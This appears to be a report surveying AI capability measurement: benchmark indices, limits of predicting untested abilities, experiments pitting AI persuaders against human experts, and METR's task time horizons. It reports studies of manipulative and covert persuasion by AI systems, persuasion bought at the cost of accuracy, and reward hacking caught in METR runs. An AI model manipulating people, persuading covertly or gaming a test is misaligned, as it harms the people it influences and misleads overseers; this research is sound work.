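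Models learned this game less well than their general benchmark scores suggested in June, but by the autumn they learned it better than the July result suggested. The test itself may explain some of the difference. When a model's record of play exceeds a set length, software replaces it with a summary, and changing that limit shifted scores by more than two objectives. A shorter limit helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Fable 5. An outside audit concluded that the set-up might not bring out models' full ability to learn, and Epoch AI largely agrees.

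It is also unclear whether models improved through general progress or through training on similar games, an approach Epoch AI thought in July would plausibly work. Only general progress would be a reason to expect similar gains in persuasion.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best case for a general ability comes from attempts to summarise many benchmarks in one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so a plain average would favour models that took the easy ones. The method instead estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time:

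score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

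Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They write that a single number cannot capture a model's capabilities, but the formula still fits well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation (R²) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

These figures describe scores that were used to fit the index. In a harder test, Ho and colleagues used the index to predict models' time horizons, which were not part of the fit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified did worse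 than guessing the average. Combining many tests therefore removes a lot of noise and leaves a measure that is useful for prediction.

Release dates probably explain part of this success. Later models are better at almost everything, so any two measures of AI progress will correlate over a few years of releases. An R² of 0.85 across several generations does not show whether the stronger of two models released in the same month also has the longer time horizon. Time horizons are also measured on tasks where researchers can define and measure success, so they don't represent abilities that nobody knows how to score.

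Separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show how models' strengths differ at a given time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's models have scored higher in software engineering than on the general index. Their mathematics scores have been lower than their general scores, but the gap may be shrinking, since two recent models came within a point.

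Epoch AI set the ECI's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If the separate indices rise at the same pace, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress. The gap is real but modest, which suggests that a model's general index is a fair guide to its rank in either domain.

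Small differences on the index deserve little weight. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 overall, two points behind Astra, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) already listed it at 166 in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*. Larger differences are more informative, such as the record 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in the November edition.

All of these indices compare models with each other. If every model were bad at a task by human standards, the task would count as difficult, and the best model would still get a high score. Astra's 170 and 164 therefore don't show whether it is further ahead of people in mathematics than in software. The jaggedness index measures that kind of unevenness, which a single number for general capability cannot. A place at the top of the index also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026) found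 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### Why do benchmark scores correlate?

Psychologists commonly study patterns of this kind with factor analysis. They look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many test scores. If a single factor explains most of the correlations, it is called a general factor. In studies of people, researchers often treat the general factor as a measure of intelligence.

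Kearns reports that Burnell and others in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac in 2024, applied this tool to language models. Ruan and others used a related method, principal component analysis, to reduce benchmark scores to a few numbers and then predict results on new tasks. Both approaches estimate capability more robustly than any single benchmark does, but Kearns argues that their dominant factor mostly reflects model size, meaning the number of parameters that training adjusts.

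Among schoolchildren of all ages, taller children know more words, because older children are both taller and better educated. A factor analysis of height and vocabulary would find a strong common factor, but among ten-year-olds height would be almost useless for predicting vocabulary. Similarly, benchmark scores will correlate strongly across a mix of small and large language models, because large models beat small ones at nearly everything. Those correlations are much less useful for comparing two models of the same size.

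Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, explicitly treats size as an influence on a model's capabilities, which then produce its scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the method no longer had the dominant factor, and it described the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted performance on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than Ruan's approach. So several distinct capabilities seem to lie behind the scores, and estimating them separately helps with prediction.

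Size drives the correlations, which still gives some basis for predicting untested abilities. As Kearns explains, larger models with more data and computation become steadily better at predicting the next word of Internet text. This text contains political arguments and personal advice as well as mathematics, so a model that predicts all of it better is likely to have improved at producing all of it. A larger successor to a persuasive model will probably be more persuasive, even if nobody has tested it. This reasoning works best for the initial training on text and less well for the later stages, in which developers concentrate on tasks that a computer can check.

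No statistical method can make up for the missing test results. In a table with a row for every model and a column for every ability, the columns for persuasion and month-long planning would be mostly blank. Factor analysis can show how the completed columns relate to each other, but not how they relate to the blank ones. The completed columns are also a skewed sample, because researchers and developers favour abilities that are easy to test and train. A factor shared by all of them might be general intelligence, or it might be skill at short problems with checkable answers. More tests of the same kind would strengthen the evidence for a shared factor without showing which of the two it is.

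### The limit on prediction from a single factor

Even if there is a single general factor, there is a limit to what tests can reveal about an untested domain. A simple mathematical model shows where it comes from. Suppose that scores in every domain have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across AI models. Each score in a tested domain is the sum of a part that depends on the common factor F and a part that is specific to the domain:

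tested score = λF + √(1 − λ²) × specific part

The loading λ is the domain's correlation with the factor F. For simplicity, all tested domains have the same loading. The untested domain follows the same formula with its own loading, u. F and the specific parts each have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of one another, so domains have only F in common, and any two tested domains have a correlation of λ².

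An evaluator averages the scores in k tested domains to predict the score in the untested one. The covariance of this average with the untested score is uλ, because they share only F. The variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)λ²) / k, which falls as k grows because the specific parts tend to cancel out. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the correlation:

correlation = uλ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)λ²)

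This is u multiplied by a fraction that depends only on the tests. The fraction cannot exceed 1, since kλ² is at most 1 + (k − 1)λ² when λ is at most 1. With a loading of 0.9, the fraction is 0.900 for one tested domain, 0.988 for ten and 0.999 for a hundred. By testing more domains, the evaluator measures the common factor more precisely, but the correlation never exceeds u.

Suppose a system scores two standard deviations above the average model on a battery of ten tested domains, each with a loading of 0.9. If r is the correlation between the battery score and the score in an untested domain, the system's expected score in that domain is 2r standard deviations above average, and the standard deviation around this expectation is √(1 − r²). If scores are normally distributed, the results are as follows.

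| Loading of the untested domain (u) | Correlation with the battery | Expected score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 to 1.6 |

If the untested domain has a loading of 0.9, the system is almost certainly well above the average model there too. With a loading of 0.5, it has roughly a one in eight chance of being worse than the average model, and about the same chance of being more than two standard deviations better, which would be a larger lead than it had on the tests.

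The loadings in this example are invented, and nobody has measured u for most untested abilities. The unit is also the standard deviation among AI models, not among people. A system two standard deviations above the average model could be far worse than an ordinary person if all models are bad at the task, as they were in the first tests with Earthborne Rangers. Even a below-average model could be superhuman if all models are excellent at it. To determine whether a system is superhuman in an untested domain, researchers need a human baseline in that domain.

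The assumption that tested domains share nothing except F is also generous. They may share a second factor, such as the amount of training that developers devote to problems with checkable answers. Suppose this second factor accounts for half of the variance that the tested domains share and plays no role in the untested domain. The tests would still correlate with each other at 0.81, so an evaluator could not detect the second factor from those correlations. But an untested domain with a loading of 0.9 on the factor that all the domains share would correlate at most 0.64 with the battery, however many tests the battery contained.

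Estimating u requires measuring the neglected ability in several models and comparing the results with their benchmark scores. Even with 20 models, the estimate would be imprecise. If researchers found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The correlation could also be negative in some domains, as the poorer poker of some newer models suggests, and a higher general score would then predict worse performance.

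### Rival descriptions of the same success

An evaluator who assumes a high value of u has in effect decided how to describe what the tests measured. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) analyses this decision using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's concept of projectibility. A projection extends a finding from observed cases to cases not yet observed, and projectibility concerns whether a particular projection is warranted.

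Goodman's best-known example concerns emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue equally well. The first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after that date will be green and the second predicts that it will be blue, and the evidence alone cannot show which property to project.

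The same benchmark results often fit several ordinary descriptions, even without invented words like "grue". Reynolds takes legal questions as an example. A model that answers them correctly might be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about a text it has been given, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every item on the test, but they lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding current law, comparing sources and citing them. More questions of the original kind would not help to choose between them.

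Researchers have tested whether leading models' strength at short puzzle games extends to Earthborne Rangers, a card game. Before July 2026, the models' success at the puzzles fitted both "good at learning new games" and "good at short puzzles". The first Earthborne Rangers results supported the narrower description. Later results favour the broader one, at least for the newest models, although they fit "good at learning card games from notes" just as well.

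Goodman's answer to the riddle was entrenchment. People are entitled to project "green" because they have successfully projected it many times before, which they have not done with "grue". Reynolds does not regard entrenchment as sufficient, and it can mislead when applied to AI. "Mathematical ability" is an entrenched description of people, because teachers and employers have long used mathematics results to predict how people will do at other work. Language models have a track record of only a few years, and it includes models that excel at competition mathematics but trail the average person at visual puzzles.

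An obvious objection to this argument is that rival descriptions exist for every generalisation, including the ones that science and everyday life depend on, so their mere existence can't be a reason to reject a claim. Reynolds accepts this and does not offer a general solution to the problem of induction. A generalisation is doubtful when there is a specific reason to think that a difference between the tested and untested cases will change the result. There is often such a reason with language models, because developers train heavily on tasks that resemble the tests, and untested tasks may be much longer or involve people who react to what the model does.

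Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can support a projection. Evaluators can test a sample of the target cases directly, or deliberately vary a feature they suspect affects the result. They can also draw on background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter, or check whether a pattern holds in a new setting, such as a different family of models. For example, a mathematics score could support a claim about planning if the relationship between the two held as plans became longer and feedback became rarer. Reynolds would record each projection as supported, defeated or unresolved, and would not combine the verdicts into an overall score, because that would hide which part of the argument is weak.

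### When sound links do not make a sound chain

Claims about general ability often rest on several projections in a row. An evaluator might argue that a model's mathematics score shows it reasons well, that models that reason well also plan well, and that the model will therefore run a long project competently. Reynolds's main point is that such a chain can fail even if there is good evidence for every link.

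Two abilities can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. Suppose that, across models, mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.7 with coding scores, and coding scores have a correlation of 0.7 with planning ability. The correlation between mathematics and planning could still be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, because the part of coding ability that goes with mathematics may differ from the part that goes with planning. Checking the two known correlations more carefully would not solve this problem, and someone would have to compare mathematics with planning directly.

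In practice, the links often come from different studies whose results do not quite fit together. One study might test a language model on legal questions, while another examines memos that a firm's lawyers have corrected after using a product built on that model. Both are about "legal reasoning", but the second measures the combined work of people and software rather than the model's answers alone. The results form a chain only if the first study's conclusion supplies the second's starting point. Reynolds would check whether the two match in system, population of cases, conditions, outcome measured and period.

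Even a perfect match may not be enough, because two studies can rely on incompatible assumptions or use overlapping data that makes them falsely appear independent. Reynolds concedes that existing theories of test validity already require evaluators to justify every assumption in an argument. The proposed audit makes it harder to overlook the assumptions that link separate pieces of evidence, which matters in AI because different organisations usually produce those pieces.

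Reynolds also gives a real case from legal research, where companies advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up real documents before answering. Looking up documents is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished product makes none. When Magesh and others tested such tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

The same mistake can make a system look weaker than it is. A model that forgets what it has learned when used on its own may still be able to manage a long project, because the product customers use may keep notes, run for days and divide the work among several copies of the model. A developer could wrongly conclude that the model can't manage one, even with good evidence that it forgets on its own and that people who cannot remember earlier steps cannot manage a long project.

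## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

Researchers have tested AI systems directly against human persuaders. In typed conversations with strangers, leading models from 2025 and 2026 changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Researchers know much less about persuasion by voice, between people who trust each other, or over months, and one eight-week field experiment found little effect.

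### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

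A charity's chatbot can persuade people rationally by explaining what a donation will buy, or manipulate them by inventing a deadline. An experiment that records only whether people gave money does not distinguish between the two. Most experiments on AI persuasion have this limitation, so a large effect may come from good arguments, tricks, or both.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader and then rate it again. Some would have changed their rating anyway, so researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which might chat about an unrelated subject. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for participants' initial ratings. If the average is 62 after persuasion and 50 in the control group, the effect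 is 12 points.

Some experiments measure behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition or give away part of their payment. Researchers compare AI with people by randomly assigning participants to a human or an AI persuader and subtracting one effect from the other. An experiment without human persuaders can show that an AI system is persuasive, but not that it is more persuasive than a person.

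### Early contests with ordinary people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online for ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, gender and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement with its side than a human opponent without them. This is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human opponents.

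Participants had to argue for an assigned side themselves, and most kinds of debate tended to harden their views, so GPT-4 succeeded partly by avoiding a backlash. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error, but the finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive than people stands.

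The human debaters had no financial reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid persuaders for success and quiz takers for correct answers. The main experiment had 1,242 participants and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

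Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest when they argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. However, people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude's arguments explain only about a third of the wrong answers its quiz takers gave. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did significantly better than the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

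*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available studies and found an average difference in persuasiveness between models and people of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The results varied with the model, the design of the conversation and the subject. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still said only that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments.

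### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much stronger human opponents. The models were GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. In three experiments on opinions, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals, for a median of 14 minutes.

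Participants did not know whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament and canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

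| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of a conversation (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems. Individual estimates are rough because each person held a limited number of conversations.

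This is good evidence that AI systems are superhuman, in nearly the strict sense, at persuading strangers in short typed conversations about policy. The remaining doubt is whether the people tested were the best human persuaders, since Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

### How much of the lead is speed?

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

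A campaign that works by text message can use the AI at full speed, so the lead is real in that setting. But the tie suggests that the models won by saying more rather than by finding arguments that people could not think of. The software also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

Speech might narrow the gap, because people talk several times faster than the roughly 34 words a minute the debaters typed, while a talking AI has to keep to a speed its listener can follow. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found language models persuasive in audio as well as text, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave testing AI against experts in spoken conversation to future research.

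The models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 under the speed limit. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. This does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the speed limit changed the pace, length and content of messages together. A long list of facts may also persuade people just by looking like a strong case.

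### Does general ability make a model more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, with 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. The experiments had no human persuaders, but they show what makes one model more persuasive than another.

A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion, but the relationship was too weak to detect among models that companies had refined with their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

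Deliberate training can also make AI systems more persuasive. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a listener's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 was the least, although its developer had reported a score on Humanity's Last Exam about twice that of OpenAI's earlier o3. The differences were modest. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22 percentage points and Grok 4 by 19.

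All the models in the first experiment were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which Claude 3.5 had not been in an earlier study. On immigration, the models' average effect was 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to gains in general ability. That may explain differences between generations of models, but Grok 4's position suggests that exam scores poorly predict which of several contemporary models persuades best. The comparison with advertisements is uneven, because the videos lasted at most a minute, while the chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation.

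A model's measured persuasiveness also depends on how it is prompted. In the 2025 experiments, an instruction to argue with facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. When Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction to GPT-4.1, its effect fell from 17 percentage points to 13, so a tester who used only that instruction would have underestimated the model.

### Persuasion and accuracy

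The methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed a fact-check. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% passed when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every persuasive feature switched on would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

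The models' errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a reason they persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

The trade-off also varies between models. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up, so accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the system.

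### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, conversations with models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

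The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing with information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. The correlation between the two kinds of effect was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. The experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions, respectively, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Still, a benchmark that measures opinion change could wrongly rank models' ability to raise money or defraud people.

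The contest with experts also tested behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average share donated by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers by 6.6. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, but the canvassers may have been less persuasive when typing, and participants could give up at most £1.

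Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation as part of Google DeepMind's safety research. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using decisions about public policy, investments and health supplements. The comparison group read one-sided information cards, so the study does not compare the model with human persuaders.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was explicitly told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only a hidden goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. In the health task, explicit instructions to manipulate did make people more likely to switch sides. The frequency of manipulative techniques is therefore not a reliable measure of a model's influence.

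### The case for scepticism

Some effects are small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations moved support by two or three points out of 100. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of earlier political advertisements. The effects averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to a news report on Brewminate.

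The effects also fade, and only about a third of the American effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4, which left the AI systems only 1.5 points ahead. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

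The largest doubt is whether people would listen at all. Researchers pay survey participants to have a political conversation, and most people never seek one out. If a campaign got 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot and shifted their views by a lasting 1.9 points, the average shift across the electorate would be about 0.1 points.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use. An AI assistant covertly argued for one side of the debate on universal basic income when it found an opportunity in a conversation. Only 44% of the people assigned to covert persuasion had at least one such conversation, and the average was 1.2 over eight weeks. The result shows how hard it can be to deliver a message unobtrusively, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if an assistant raised a subject every day.

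### Scale, personalisation and long relationships

One reply to the sceptics is that AI can hold millions of conversations at once, at little cost. This scale removes the shortage of skilled human persuaders, but people still have to be willing to listen. Scale matters most where people already talk to AI systems for other reasons, or where a small shift in opinion could decide a close vote.

Personalisation has less evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. In the 2025 experiments, it increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies mostly gave models a few facts about each person or a short statement of their opinion, whereas an assistant with years of someone's private conversations would know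 far more about them.

An AI could become more or less persuasive over a long relationship with someone. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over people shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. Its influence declined significantly only when it argued for wrong answers, apparently because people learned to distrust it. An assistant that is nearly always right might keep its influence, and could then mislead people in a rare case that mattered.

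Familiarity may also help human persuaders more than AI systems. The expert contest involved strangers, but a message from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective. *Talk2AI* (2026) is an early attempt to study repeated contact, but its conversations between people and four models span only four weeks. These experiments also do not test high-stakes persuasion, such as talking someone out of their savings or talking a supervisor into trusting an unsafe AI system.

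### Why there is no cheap benchmark

A persuasion test needs new listeners for every model and every prompt. With about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the AI systems' lead to within about 1.5 points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many conversations. Paying listeners £12 an hour for 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes costs about £2,800, before any payment to human persuaders. A company can afford that, but not after every small change to a model, which is how often it can afford to run an automatic mathematics test.

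Unlike the solution to a mathematics problem, the answers also change over time, as opinions on a policy shift with the news. Results differ between countries too. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

One shortcut for testing persuasion is to use AI systems as the listeners. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read online comments on three topics. When given a person's real starting opinion, five of the models showed no systematic bias in the direction of the final opinion. But all six failed to reproduce the starting opinions, simulated opinion changes that were too frequent and too small, and could not rank the comments by how convincing people found them, which a persuasion benchmark needs.

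*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used an online forum where people state whether a reply has changed their view. Models and people agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

Better stand-ins for human listeners are possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* describes a simulated listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs as probabilities. It scored 81 for human-likeness, close to the human reference of 80, while ordinary simulated listeners scored 64. The model that chose replies for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 56,283 real conversations, and it also predicted human reactions well enough to be useful.

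That model made Llama more persuasive, so an accurate simulated listener could be used to train persuasive models as well as test them. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the expert contest, does not let researchers share most of the transcripts because they contain personal data and others could use them to train more persuasive models.

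## How much is known about AI planning over long periods?

Long-term planning combines at least three abilities, though people often treat it as one. The first is finishing a long task, such as rewriting a company's billing software. The second is long-run coherence, which means sticking to a goal and keeping an accurate record over weeks. A shop manager needs it to remember in March what a supplier promised in January. The third is strategic planning, which involves other people who have plans of their own. A negotiator's best offer, for example, depends on how the other side will respond.

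Nearly all the measurements are of long tasks, mostly in software, and AI systems are improving at these very quickly. Researchers have much less evidence on whether AI systems stay coherent over weeks, and even less on how well language models plan against human opponents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

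METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to do each task as fast as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers take two, four and eight hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it mostly uses expert estimates.

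METR then gives the AI model tools, adjusts the set-up using practice tasks, and runs the model about six times on each test task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March analysis of its statistical assumptions:

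success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

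Suppose a system completes 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and a slope of β = 1 fits these results exactly. The table compares this invented system with another that has the same h but β = 0.5.

| Human time for the task | Success rate with slope 1 | Success rate with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
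| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 24% |

Both systems have a 50% horizon of four hours, but the first has an 80% horizon of one hour and the second has one of 15 minutes. The second system's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it is less dependable on short tasks but more likely to finish a week's work.

Some figures seem to conflict partly because they use different success rates. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. In March METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour.

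A time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take people, not how long the system can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds about half the time on average, but success rates vary between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

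### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

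*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with METR's earlier ones. Astra came out about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, and a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows to about 46 hours in that time. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

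Progress has also been faster than some well-informed forecasters expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made in January. Cotra's median guess for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too conservative.

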